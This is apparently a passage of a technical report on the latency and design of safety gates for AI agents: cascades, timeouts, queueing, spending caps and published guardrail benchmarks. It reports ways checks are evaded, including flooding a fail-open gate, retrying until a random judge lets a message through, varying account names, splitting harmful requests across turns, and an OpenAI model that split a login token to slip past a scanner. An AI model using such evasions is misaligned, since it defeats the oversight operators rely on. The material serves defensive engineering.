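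An output check that runs while the model writes must keep pace with it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the check's time per decision by the model's time per token, and a ratio below one means that the check keeps up on average. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a gate that reads replies token by token, needs 23.7 milliseconds per token when it handles 64 replies at once. It would keep up with a model that writes a token every 40 milliseconds, but not with one that meets the 15-millisecond limit in MLCommons's current tests for interactive use. A gate can also shorten the delay by postponing part of its work. *Protect* (2025) describes one that returns its verdict on a text after a median of 65 milliseconds and sends the written explanation later.

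In a cascade, a fast check settles the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to a slower check. Suppose the first check takes 20 milliseconds and sends 5% of requests to a second that takes 800 milliseconds. The average latency is 20 + 0.05 × 800, or 60 milliseconds, which fits easily into a budget of 300. But one request in 20 takes 820 milliseconds, so the p99 is also 820. It would fall to 20 only if the first check sent fewer than 1% of requests to the second.

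A 300-millisecond timeout would make this cascade's second check useless, because every request that reached it would time out. Those are the requests that the first check could not judge. Only 5% of all requests would get no verdict, but if the gate failed open, it would let all of them through.

The saving also depends on which requests go to the slow check. Bhavsar recommends calling the slow checks only when a request passes the fast ones. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so nearly all of it would pass and go on to the slow check. If the first check in the example blocked 1% of requests and sent on the rest, the average would be 812 milliseconds. A cascade needs a first check that can clear requests as well as block them. Uber considered a cascade that compared each request with known examples and sent only the unclear cases to a language model, but rejected it because it would have had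 to maintain both the examples and the model.

The cascade's speed also depends on its traffic. If a new topic or a deliberate attack doubles the share of doubtful requests to 10%, the average latency rises only to 100 milliseconds, but the slow check must handle twice as many requests.

### Why percentiles do not add

When checks run in sequence, their average latencies add up, but their latency percentiles do not. Suppose two checks each normally take 20 milliseconds and occasionally take 500, independently of each other.

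| How often each check is slow | p99 of each check | Sum of the two p99s | Actual p99 of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of requests | 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 520 ms |
| 0.8% of requests | 20 ms | 40 ms | 520 ms |

In the first case, both checks are slow together in only 0.04% of requests, so the sum of their p99s is far too high. In the second, each check is slow too rarely to affect its own p99, but one or the other is slow in 1.6% of requests, so the sum is far too low. If the checks shared an overloaded server and always slowed down together, the pair's p99 in the first case would equal the sum, 1,000 milliseconds.

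An operator therefore can't work out the p99 of a governance layer from the p99 of each product in it, and has to time whole requests. Even for a single gate, adding up the component times can underestimate how long a request takes. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), the components of one version took 38 milliseconds in total, while whole requests took 53 milliseconds on average and 326 at p99.

A request that must wait for several parallel checks is delayed more often than any one check is. If five checks are each late for 1% of requests, and their delays are independent, 4.9% of requests (1 − 0.99⁵) wait for at least one late verdict. To keep that share at 1%, each check could be late for only 0.2% of requests.

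Engineers at Google made this argument in 2013 about web services that consult many servers at once. If each server is slow for 1% of requests, a request that needs replies from 100 servers is slow 63% of the time. A governance layer has far fewer gates, but an assistant that works in many steps passes through them repeatedly. A task with 20 tool calls and five checks on each call also involves 100 checks, so at the same 1% rate, 63% of such tasks would have at least one slow check. One of Google's remedies was to send a second copy of a slow request to another server and use whichever reply came first. This helps when the server is slow, but not when the text itself takes a long time to check.

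### From load to missing verdicts

A busy gate returns more verdicts late, and a timeout turns late verdicts into missing ones. The simplest model of a gate under load is a single server that checks requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random, and the time per check varies randomly around an average s, with short times more common than long ones (an exponential distribution). The load L is the share of time the server is busy. If a check takes 20 milliseconds on average, the server can handle 50 requests a second, so 40 requests a second is a load of 80%.

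Over a long period, the number of requests at the server rises from n to n + 1 as often as it falls from n + 1 to n. Each additional request is therefore less likely by a factor of L, and a new arrival finds n others ahead of it with probability (1 − L)Lⁿ. It must wait for those n checks and then for its own. With these probabilities, the next verdict to come out is always the new request's own with probability 1 − L, however long it has already waited. The server completes a check every s milliseconds on average, so the request's chance of being finished in any given millisecond is about (1 − L)/s. The probability that it still has no verdict after a timeout t is

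e^(−(1 − L)t/s)

The table applies this formula to checks that take 20 milliseconds on average, with a timeout of 100 milliseconds. The last column shows the effective miss rate of a gate that fails open and misses 20% of the harmful items it examines, assuming harmful and harmless items are equally likely to be late.

| Load | Requests per second | Average time to a verdict | Late | Timely verdicts per second | Effective miss rate |
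|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 40 ms | 8% | 23 | 27% |
| 80% | 40 | 100 ms | 37% | 25 | 49% |
| 90% | 45 | 200 ms | 61% | 18 | 69% |

At 90% load, this gate fails to give a timely verdict on most requests, even though nothing in it is broken and its timeout is five times as long as an average check. Raising the load from 40 to 45 requests a second reduces timely verdicts from 25 to 18 a second, because the server spends much of its time on requests whose callers have given up. It could avoid part of this waste by discarding requests that have already timed out. If the gate fails open, anyone who can send enough requests can weaken it on purpose.

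Language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which differ from the simple queue because they process many requests together in a batch. *HaloGuard 2.0* takes 22.2 milliseconds to read the next token of one reply and 23.7 milliseconds to read the next token of each of 64 replies in a batch. Processing the 64 replies one at a time would take 1.4 seconds.

Uber's measurements on a single processor follow the same pattern. As traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, the median stayed between 19 and 25 milliseconds and the p90 between 57 and 61. The p99 rose from 77 to 104 milliseconds, passing 100 at 30 requests a second. An operator who watched only the median would have missed this effect of load on the slowest calls. A one-at-a-time server with a 20-millisecond average would have no spare capacity at 50 requests a second, and its queue would keep growing, but Uber's processor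 was less than 65% busy throughout. These times exclude the network and the application, and they are hard to reconcile with the 95-millisecond median that Uber's paper gives for the same model in its comparison of candidates.

Batching delays queues but does not prevent them. IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body, warns that the speed of each request depends on the length of the text and on how many other requests the server is handling at once. Once the batch is full, new requests must wait, and late verdicts can increase as steeply as in the simple queue. Real traffic also tends to come in bursts, for example when an office opens. The percentages in the table therefore illustrate how load affects a gate and are not a forecast for any particular one.

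### Choosing a timeout

A short timeout discards verdicts that were about to arrive. In the simple queue, keeping late verdicts to 1% requires a timeout of 184 milliseconds at 50% load, 461 milliseconds at 80% and 921 milliseconds at 90%.

Dividing the latency budget into fixed portions causes more late verdicts than setting a single deadline for all the gates. Suppose four gates in sequence share 300 milliseconds, and each has its own server at half load. If each gate has a separate timeout of 75 milliseconds, at least one verdict is late for 49% of requests. With a single deadline of 300 milliseconds, this falls to 6%, because a slow gate can use the time left over from a fast one.

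For a single request, waiting longer is often worth the cost. In the accounts office, blocking a message without a verdict costs £1.98 on average. When the input classifier is working, its misses and false blocks still cost about £1.02 per message, so a verdict saves 96p. If a second of the employee's time costs a penny, waiting another second pays off as long as the verdict has more than a 1% chance of arriving in that second. A slow gate may meet this condition for a long time and a crashed gate never does, but the caller cannot tell which one it is waiting for.

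Long timeouts do the most damage when a gate stops responding altogether, because every request then stays open until its timeout expires. At 40 requests a second, a timeout of 100 milliseconds leaves four requests open at once, the five seconds in Traefik's examples leaves 200, and the ten seconds that Park and colleagues use by default leaves 400. A caller with a five-second timeout and room for 100 open requests is full two and a half seconds after the gate stops. New requests then wait or fail, even if they don't need that gate. A circuit breaker can limit this damage only after it has detected the failure.

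The gate's p99 latency under the heaviest expected load is a sensible minimum for the timeout if the operator can accept losing 1% of verdicts. The latency budget and the number of requests that the caller can hold open set the maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no timeout will work, and the operator needs a faster check or more servers.

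## Stateless gates and decisions that need history

An operator can relieve an overloaded gate by adding servers, provided that any server can check any request. A stateless gate meets this condition, because its verdict depends only on what it receives and on fixed software:

verdict = f(request, rule version, model version)

The request is everything the caller sends, such as the text, a proposed tool call, the user's role and any history. A gate made of written rules has no model, so the third input does not apply.

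All copies of the gate compute the same function, so a request can go to any free copy. When a copy crashes, its checks in progress fail, but no stored information is lost and another copy can take over immediately. A caller that gets no reply can safely retry, since a second check gives the same verdict and changes nothing. An operator who keeps past requests can also replay them against new rules before they take effect to see which verdicts would change. Replay requires complete requests, including any personal data they contain.

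If the connection drops while the accounts assistant is sending an invoice, checking the e-mail again is safe, but sending it again may deliver it twice. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes software for running agents that marks the outcome of such an action as unknown after a crash and does not blindly repeat it.

### When the same request gets a different verdict

A language model used as a judge usually picks each word of its answer at random, with more likely words picked more often. The random draw is a fourth input to the function, but the stored request does not include it. Replaying the request may therefore produce a different verdict, even though the gate stores nothing between requests.

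Suppose a judge blocks a certain kind of borderline message 70% of the time. Two runs on the same message disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. If 200 of 10,000 stored requests are of this kind, a replay changes about 84 verdicts even if the rules haven't changed. A new rule that changes 50 verdicts would be hard to detect amid that random variation. The operator can get a baseline by first replaying the requests under the old rules.

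Random verdicts also make retries less safe. If a judge blocks a harmful message 90% of the time, someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A stateless gate has no record of the earlier refusals.

Most models have a temperature setting that controls randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most likely word. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) sets the temperature to zero for a classification step so that others can reproduce its results. This helps, but *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes runs at temperature zero as only near-deterministic. Rounding can differ when a server processes the same request in a different batch, which is sometimes enough to change a word. Replay also fails if the hosting company updates the model without renaming it.

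### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source packages, in April 2026. The Agent Control Specification is a newer module of the toolkit. The toolkit's policy engine is a stateless gate that intercepts each agent action before it runs. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, a third-party summary, these actions include tool calls, access to resources and messages between agents. Operators can write rules in YAML, a simple text format, or in Rego or Cedar, two languages for access policies. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* says the stateless design makes the engine easier to copy across servers and to audit, and claims a 99th-percentile latency below 0.1 milliseconds.

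Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) has more detailed figures.

| What the test timed | Median | p99 | Actions per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.009 ms | 0.032 ms | 103,315 |
| Rules, trust score, privilege check and audit log | 0.069 ms | 0.416 ms | 11,227 |

The claim of 0.1 milliseconds therefore holds for the rules but not for the full set of checks. Microsoft ran the tests on one Windows PC, inside a single program, without network traffic or other input and output. Each test discarded 100 warm-up runs and timed 1,000 more, so each p99 depends on about ten slow runs. Larger rule sets made little difference; the median for 100 rules was 0.019 milliseconds. In a separate post, Microsoft says latency was often below a millisecond in local testing and advises developers to measure their own deployments.

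These are Microsoft's own figures for evaluating rules. None of the timed components is a classifier, although the launch post lists one among the toolkit's defences against hijacked goals. The benchmark confirms that checks in ordinary code add little latency, but it doesn't measure how long it takes to check the meaning of a text.

The toolkit as a whole keeps a history. Its trust score depends on an agent's past behavior, and each entry in its audit log is cryptographically linked to earlier ones. Writing to the log accounts for 68% of the median time in the full test.

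### Spending caps and rate limits

A stateless gate can refuse any single payment above $50, but it cannot enforce a daily total, because it has no record of earlier payments. It cannot enforce a limit of 20 e-mails an hour for the same reason.

Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, sent 500 transfer requests from one agent to two versions of a gate. Both used the same scoring code, but one received a zero whenever it looked up the agent's history. That version approved all 500 requests because each was acceptable alone. The other approved two, referred eight for review and refused 490. The result follows directly from the design, but it clearly shows what a gate without history can miss. The test included no legitimate burst of transfers, so it did not measure the rate of false blocks.

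Giving each copy of the gate access to the running total is not enough to enforce a cap. Suppose an assistant may spend $100 a day and has already spent $90. Two of its tasks each propose an $8 payment at the same moment, and each proposal goes to a different copy.

1. The first copy reads the total of $90, calculates that the payment would bring it to $98, and approves.
2. Before the first copy records its payment, the second also reads $90 and approves.
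3. Both payments go ahead, and the assistant has spent $106.

If each copy then writes its own result to the database, the recorded total is $98, which doesn't show the overspending. The possible overspending grows with the number of simultaneous requests. Ten payments of $8 that all passed the check at $90 would bring the actual total to $170.

Khan reproduced this race with three tasks that shared a cap of 60 cost units. Each task made one model call that cost 23 units. All three passed the check before any had recorded its cost, and together they spent 69 units in each of 30 trials. The trials barely varied, so they demonstrate the mechanism but provide little evidence of how often it occurs in practice. Khan also collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending by AI agents from public bug reports, and linked 11 catalogue entries to this race. The collection shows that the problem recurs,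 but not how common it is.

The remedy is an atomic reservation, in which a shared store checks the total and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. The first copy reserves $8, which brings the total to $98. The second copy's reservation would bring it to $106, so the store rejects it. In Khan's experiment, reservations under a lock kept all 30 trials within the cap.

Reservations can cause false blocks when the final cost is unknown. Khan's gate set aside 31 units for each 23-unit call, so it admitted only one of the three calls, although two would have fitted under the cap. Khan's default estimates are four to six times the actual cost. Counting the text exactly brings the estimate close to the actual cost but takes about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call.

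A lost reply can also let spending exceed the cap. If the first $8 payment goes out but its confirmation never arrives, the gate may assume that the payment failed and release the reservation. It can then approve another $8, and the total again reaches $106. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) therefore keeps a reservation in force until there is trustworthy evidence of what happened, or writes the money off permanently. Retrying the check is also no longer automatically safe, because the store may reserve the money twice unless the repeated request carries the same identifier as the original.

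### The cost of a shared store

Looking up a history takes far longer than applying a rule to it. Fernandez's gate takes less than a microsecond to make a decision, but it looks up the agent's history four times per request. Fernandez added a delay to each lookup and measured how many requests ten parallel workers could handle.

| Delay per lookup | Delay per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
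| None | None | 920,000 |
| 0.25 ms | 1 ms | 4,100 |
| 1 ms | 4 ms | 1,600 |
| 5 ms | 20 ms | 470 |

Even the longest of these delays takes up only 7% of a 300-millisecond latency budget. More workers would raise the throughput, except for reservations against a single total, which must be processed one at a time. If each reservation occupies the total for five milliseconds, the store can process at most 200 a second against that total. One company's payments are unlikely to reach this limit, but a service with one cap for all its customers might.

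Fernandez also tested Redis, a common database for such counters. Throughput was about 2,300 requests a second when each request needed seven or eight exchanges with the database, and 4,200 after batching cut the exchanges to two. Redis ran on the same machine as the gate, so a database on another machine would probably be slower.

The store is also a new point of failure. If the gate and the store each independently fail to respond to 0.1% of requests, the share of payments that get no verdict doubles to 0.2%. The caller's timeout also has to cover the store's reply as well as the check. An outage of the store affects every copy of the gate, so adding copies offers no protection. During an outage, the gate either stops enforcing the spending cap, if it fails open, or stops all payments, if it fails closed.

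An operator can avoid some of this dependence by dividing the money among the copies in advance. Each copy can then approve payments without contacting the others, but if $10 is left and two copies hold $5 each, neither can approve an $8 payment. Moving money between the copies requires them to communicate. Zhu and Wang prove that this compromise is unavoidable, because if the connection between copies breaks, money that both can still spend may be spent twice.

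*Concordat* (2026) describes software in which an agent that delegates work gives part of its budget to the agent that receives it. An early version accepted negative transfers, which let a delegating agent increase its own budget.

### History can also mislead

A gate that uses an agent's history can make mistakes that a stateless gate cannot. In another of Fernandez's experiments, an agent read public data 11 times and then requested a sensitive transfer. An early version of the scoring rules counted all the agent's requests together, so the harmless reads raised the transfer's risk score from 50 to 70. The gate refused the transfer, which it would have referred for review without the reads.

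Fernandez corrected this by counting each combination of agent, action and resource separately, but these narrower counters are easier to evade. When an agent repeated the same sensitive request ten times, the gate refused seven. When the agent changed the account name each time, the repetition rule never triggered and all ten requests went to review. The operator must decide which past events count as similar, and a determined attacker can look for changes that make similar requests count as different.

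### Harm spread over a conversation

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes between direct harm, which a monitor can recognise from a single message, and decomposition attacks, which split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. In a harder version of these attacks, every second message is innocent and unrelated to the attack. A gate that reads only the last two messages would then receive just one part of the harmful request.

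*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) runs the detector JDPI twice on the same set of conversations, once with only the current user message and once with all user messages so far. A single flagged message was enough to flag the whole conversation.

| Input | Harmful conversations missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Current message | 6.3% | 51.2% |
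| All user messages so far | 4.2% | 22.0% |

The percentages match a set of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. If those were the numbers, misses fell only from nine to six, while false alarms fell from 42 to 18. The main benefit of history here was fewer false blocks. The high initial false-alarm rate is partly due to the flagging rule, since a detector that wrongly flags 7% of messages would flag about half of all ten-message conversations if its errors were independent. A second classifier in the same test flagged every conversation with either input, so adding history does not correct a badly set threshold.

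*SpecGuard* (2026) reports a larger gain in detection. When its monitor had evidence about how a conversation developed over time, it caught 25, 172 and 184 more harmful conversations on three datasets and raised 1, 14 and 5 more false alarms.

More history can also make a detector worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested GradSafe, which looks for signs of danger in a model's gradients, which indicate how training on a text would change the model. The paper measured the probability that GradSafe scores a harmful conversation higher than a harmless one. This was 0.81 with a single turn, about 0.05 lower with three turns, and lowest with the full history. The paper attributes the decline to extra text diluting a local signal. The studies used different detectors and data, so they do not contradict each other, but an operator cannot assume that a detector built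 for single messages will improve when it receives the whole conversation.

A gate needs only a little context to recognize some harmful replies. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a classifier from Anthropic that judges each part of a reply together with the prompt and the conversation. A reply in coded language may look harmless alone but be recognizably harmful when read with the prompt that defined the code.

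### Harm spread over a series of actions

Agents can also cause harm through a series of actions that a gate would allow individually. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that worked autonomously for long periods during limited internal use. When a scanner blocked one of its actions because it contained a login token, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later, so the scanner never received the whole token. The incident is useful evidence that the problem occurs outside designed experiments. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can suspend a session. It then replayed a small set of earlier situations and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, but it gives no rates, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitor works.

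Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, tested a live agent that could combine permitted disclosures into one the user had not agreed to. It did so in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that only compared actions with the user's task did not measurably reduce these violations, while one that checked the combined effect prevented all of them.

The same paper identifies violations that no record of a single session can reveal. Suppose a scheduling assistant is allowed to tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. It offers Tuesday when the user has a confidential interview on Monday, and Wednesday when the Monday appointment is an ordinary meeting. Either offer is acceptable on its own, but the choice of day leaks the reason. A monitor that examines only one session can't catch the leak without also blocking acceptable offers. To avoid this, it must compare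 sessions that differ only in the hidden reason. In a test of this kind, nine language models almost always approved the individual actions but flagged the violation when they received both sessions together. If an agent behaves randomly, even many comparisons can provide only statistical evidence of a violation.

Violations that build up over several actions are also harder to detect with monitors that keep a history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested one such monitor on 120 violations. It detected 38 of the 40 single-action violations (95%) and 69 of the 80 that built up over several actions (86%). Of the remaining 13, it missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. The monitor added a median of 24 milliseconds per check and needed no further calls to a language model.

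*Tether* (2026) reports even better results for coding agents. Tether runs each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system, records its effects, and checks them against rules that take earlier actions into account. It blocked all attacks within its scope and fewer than 5% of harmless actions. Because Tether uses both the effects of actions and their history, the result does not show how much the history contributed.

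### Where to keep the history

A gate can stay stateless if a trusted service writes the relevant facts into the request and signs them cryptographically, so that the gate can detect any alteration. This works well for facts that a payment doesn't change, such as a user's role or the largest permitted payment, but not for a balance. A signed statement that the assistant has spent $90 still looks valid after the next payment, so two copies of the gate can each accept it and approve $8. Zhu and Wang discuss an existing protocol whose tokens carry a spending ceiling but leave the running total to other software. If each statement were valid only once, the copies would again need a shared store to record which ones they had accepted.

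A request can also carry the whole conversation, so that the gate needs no memory, but the gate then rereads the early messages at every turn. In a conversation of 20 messages with 200 tokens each, a gate that reads only the newest message processes 4,000 tokens in total, and one that rereads everything processes 42,000. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that converts each message into a compact summary and combines the summaries. On 14,038 conversations, the detector had half the false-positive rate of the best competing model. The researchers work for Zscaler, a security vendor. With either method, the history must come from a component that the user and the agent cannot edit, and that history doesn't include other sessions.

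A shared store can track information across sessions and agents. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) keeps this store in the governance layer instead of relying on an agent's memory. If one agent reads a sensitive value and another later tries to send it, the gate can match the two events. *PolicyGuide* (2026) tracks which steps of a procedure an agent has completed, so it can prompt the agent to finish the missing steps before a risky call instead of merely blocking the call.

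Replay becomes harder once a verdict depends on stored history. To reproduce one verdict, the operator must have logged both the request and the history that the gate looked up. To test a new rule, the operator has to replay the whole day's payments in order, because if the rule would have refused the fifth payment, the total before the sixth would have been lower. The result is still approximate, because the agent might have acted differently after a refusal.

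The third arrangement puts a fast stateless gate in front of every action and runs a slower monitor, which keeps a history, behind the gate. Because the monitor is asynchronous, some actions take effect before it responds. If an agent acts every two seconds and the monitor takes ten seconds to respond, about five more actions go through after the one that completes a harmful pattern. This may be acceptable for reading files or drafting text, which an operator can stop or discard. The pipeline can wait for the monitor to catch up before an action that nobody can reverse, such as sending an e-mail to an outsider. To enforce a spending cap, the pipeline must always reserve the amount before making the payment.

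## Measured speed of safety checks

Published figures for how long a safety check takes range from a tenth of a millisecond to more than a second. Much of this range comes from the kind of check. Checks that apply written rules need only simple text operations, while classifiers run a neural network, and checks that reason before deciding must also write out their reasoning. Much of the remaining variation comes from the hardware, the length of the text, the number of requests in progress and which steps were timed.

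### Checks written in code

*Autonomous Topology Mutation* times two small programs that run before or after an agent's calls to models and tools. One searches text for private data, such as passport details and the keys that programs use to log in, and hides what the recipient should not have. It took 0.24 milliseconds on average and 0.35 at p99, or 0.40 at p99 when there was private data to hide. The other program repairs failed tool calls, so it isn't a safety gate. It took 0.11 milliseconds when a call succeeded, which gives a rough idea of how much time any extra code at that point adds.

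The researchers ran each program 10,000 times, one call after another, with a dummy in place of the language model. The average of 0.26 milliseconds for a repair is therefore unrealistic, because a real repair would have to wait for a model's answer. The paper doesn't name the processor or give the length of the text, although longer texts take longer to search. These gaps hardly affect the conclusion for latency budgets, because even if the search for private data took a hundred times as long, it would use only 8% of a 300-millisecond budget. Microsoft's sub-millisecond figure for its policy engine also supports this conclusion.

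These times don't show how much private data the patterns miss. The paper acknowledges that they miss some phrasings. It also reports that the full system reduced detected leaks to zero in two of three workloads, but the classifier used to count leaks was also made of patterns, so it would miss any secret that no pattern describes.

### Embedding classifiers

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, uses the list to estimate how likely the text is to be harmful. The check is fast because the embedding model is small and does not generate text.

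*Reflex-Guard* uses an embedding model with 33 million parameters, whereas large language models have billions. On a Tesla T4 graphics processor in Google Colab, the embedding took 35 milliseconds. Adding a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, brought the total to 38 milliseconds. Whole requests took longer, with a median of 41 milliseconds and an average of 53, because they also included data conversion, irregular delays in scheduling work on the processor and pauses to free memory.

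The test ran prompts one at a time and timed only 100, so its p99 of 326 milliseconds depends on the slowest one or two. A random sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of the slowest 1%, so another run could produce a very different p99.

The paper's headline figure is also misleading because it combines results from two classifiers. The abstract gives the gate a 95.9% detection rate for harmful prompts and an end-to-end latency of 37.6 milliseconds. The classifier with that detection rate averaged 70 milliseconds per whole request, with a p99 of 464 milliseconds. The 37.6 milliseconds is the sum of the component times for the other classifier. A second table lists the first classifier's average as 53 milliseconds, with no explanation for the difference. The times for competing systems, such as 255 milliseconds for Meta's Llama Guard 2, come from earlier publications,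 not from tests on the same machine. The paper also has unfilled template text in place of the author biographies. Its figures are best treated as rough until somebody repeats the measurements.

Detection varied sharply with the type of attack. At its default setting, the gate missed all 60 prompts that hid a harmful request behind a harmless purpose, such as research or teaching. A more sensitive setting caught all 60, reportedly with no false alarms among 2,000 harmless prompts. The absence of false alarms is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, in which about 5% of the prompts flagged at the less sensitive default setting were harmless. Latency is the same at both settings, so an operator cannot use a speed test to choose between them.

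### One-word verdicts from language models

A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the whole input, processing many tokens at once, and produces the first token of the answer. It then writes the rest one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. If the first stage takes 20 milliseconds and each further token takes 7 milliseconds, a one-token verdict arrives after 20 milliseconds and a 100-token answer takes 713 milliseconds.

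The gate in *Persona Guardrail* outputs a single token that means allow or block, so it spends nearly all of its time processing the input. About 93% of the input tokens are instructions and policy, which are the same for every check. The rest are the user's message or the agent's reply. The server stores its intermediate results for the shared part and reuses them, a technique called prefix caching. With a 1,000-token input, it would process only about 70 new tokens. This cuts processing time by less than 93%, because the model must still relate the new tokens to the stored ones.

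Prefix caching works only while the start of the input stays exactly the same. The rules must come before the user's message, and putting a detail that changes, such as the time of day, above them would make the stored results useless. After an operator edits the rules, each server has to process the new version in full once. Checks may therefore run faster in a benchmark that repeats one set of rules thousands of times than in a service that switches between many sets.

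Uber also saved time by choosing a model that uses only about three billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Uber compared the model with several others before deploying it.

| Model | Median latency | Legitimate requests approved | Attacks approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 81 ms | 49–67% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 170 ms | 85–93% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (deployed) | 95 ms | 99–100% | 15% |

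The fastest model would have blocked a third to a half of legitimate requests. The deployed model almost never blocked them, but it let through about twice as many attacks as the slower Qwen3-8B. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic that Uber called over the network could not consistently meet its 100-millisecond limit.

In Uber's load test, the same model's median latency was 19 to 25 milliseconds. Uber credits its new serving system with a reduction of about 30% from the previous one. That would bring 95 milliseconds down only to about 67, so it does not fully explain the gap between the two tests. Differences in prompt length, caching or which steps were timed might explain the rest, but the paper gives no explanation.

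The load test covers only inputs of up to 4,096 tokens. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% were longer, and Uber's system rejects such prompts before they reach the graphics processor. This protects other requests from delay but leaves about one prompt in 50 without a verdict from the model, compared with one in 1,000 at each gate in the accounts office. The application can either block these prompts, which prevents people from using it with long documents, or let them through, which allows anyone to avoid the gate by writing a long enough message.

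*Protect*, a paper from the vendor FutureAGI, measures a gate that writes its label first and an explanation afterwards. For 1,024 texts, the label was complete after a median of 65 milliseconds (p99 77) and the explanation after a median of 653 milliseconds (p99 1,100). The label is available before the explanation is written, but writing the explanation occupies the processor for several hundred milliseconds, which can delay the labels for other requests on a busy server.

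The same gate also accepts images and recordings. The median time to a label was almost equal, at 107 milliseconds for images and 105 for recordings, but the p99 was 126 milliseconds for images and 381 for recordings. An operator who compared only the medians would set a timeout that is far too short for audio.

FutureAGI also compared its gate with two other safety classifiers on one H100, a powerful data-centre processor. Each model could output at most two tokens.

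| Model | Median | p99 | Slowest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | 26 ms | 70 ms | 89 ms |
| WildGuard | 22 ms | 51 ms | 110 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 28 ms | 61 ms | 138 ms |

Protect was the slowest of the three at p99. It had the lowest maximum, which the paper emphasises, but a maximum depends on a single request out of 1,024. Two tokens are probably too few for the label that Protect normally writes between a pair of tags. If so, this test timed only the start of an answer, not a usable verdict, which would help explain why it gives 26 milliseconds when the other test gives 65.

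### Checks that reason before they decide

Some gates write out an argument before they give a verdict. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes one called ARBITER, which has eight billion parameters. It first writes the best case that a prompt is harmless, then the best case that it is harmful. It then compares the two, chooses the stronger one and labels the prompt. For harmful prompts, it also lists the words that led to the decision.

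On 500 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, ARBITER took an average of 664 milliseconds per prompt on one H100, compared with 67 for a version without reasoning. ARBITER's reasoning is limited to 24 tokens for each of two cases and 40 for the comparison. If it used all 88 tokens, the extra 597 milliseconds would come to about seven milliseconds per token. The paper doesn't report median or p99 latency.

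*Safety through Reasoning* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), an earlier study cited by Islam and colleagues, found that unrestricted reasoning increased latency by 170.7%, while reasoning limited to one sentence increased it by 34.9%. A check that took 100 milliseconds without reasoning would take 271 in the first case and 135 in the second. ARBITER's increase is 891%, even though its reasoning is short. The earlier study used eight A100 processors and batched requests, so the percentages do not show that ARBITER's method is inherently slower. The percentage also depends on how fast the check is without reasoning, because adding half a second is a larger percentage increase for a faster check.

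The gain in accuracy was modest. The paper measures accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts a gate catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The table gives scores for models trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Dataset | No reasoning | Reasoning, ordinary training | ARBITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 83.9 | 77.8 | 87.1 |
| WildGuardMix | 88.0 | 84.0 | 88.9 |
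| ToxicChat | 81.3 | 70.8 | 82.2 |

ARBITER scored 0.2 to 6.3 points higher than the version without reasoning in eight of nine comparisons, and 3.2 points lower in the ninth. The average gain was 1.5 points. The comparisons included tests on datasets that a model had not trained on.

Reasoning alone cannot explain this gain, because ARBITER also used a new training method that gives more weight to the final label and less to the reasoning text. With ordinary training, two styles of reasoning lowered the score in 17 of 18 comparisons. ARBITER includes no test of the new training method without reasoning, so the faster model might have gained as much from it.

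*Protect* also reports that when its model reasoned before giving the label, the model's F1 score for detecting violations in text fell by 2.5 to 8 points in all four categories. After reading some of the outputs, the researchers suggested that the model was overthinking and following speculative arguments. Writing an explanation after the label raised the scores for sexism and privacy but lowered them for toxicity and prompt injection (text that tries to override the model's instructions). An operator who wants explanations for an audit can therefore have the gate write them after the label instead of reasoning first.

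A slow check can be worth its delay. In the accounts office, a second of the employee's time costs a penny, so ARBITER's extra 597 milliseconds would cost about 0.6p per message. If 1% of messages are harmful and each disclosure loses £500, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point saves 5p per message, provided no other gate would have caught the harmful ones. Ignoring hardware costs, reasoning would pay for itself if it lowered the miss rate by 0.12 points. F1 scores don't show whether it does, because a higher score can come from fewer misses or fewer false alarms. The slower check also averages 664 milliseconds, more than twice the office's whole latency budget, so the office would have to relax its two-second target for the first words on screen or use the slower check only on doubtful messages.

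### The measurements side by side

The table gives medians except where a source reports only an average. None of the times include a network.

| Check | Hardware | Input and load | Median | p99 | What the clock covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for private data, *Autonomous Topology Mutation* | Not stated | Length not stated; one call at a time | 0.22 ms | 0.35 ms | The check, with a dummy model |
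| Embedding and logistic regression, *Reflex-Guard* | One T4 | Length not stated; one prompt at a time | 41 ms | 326 ms | The whole check on one machine |
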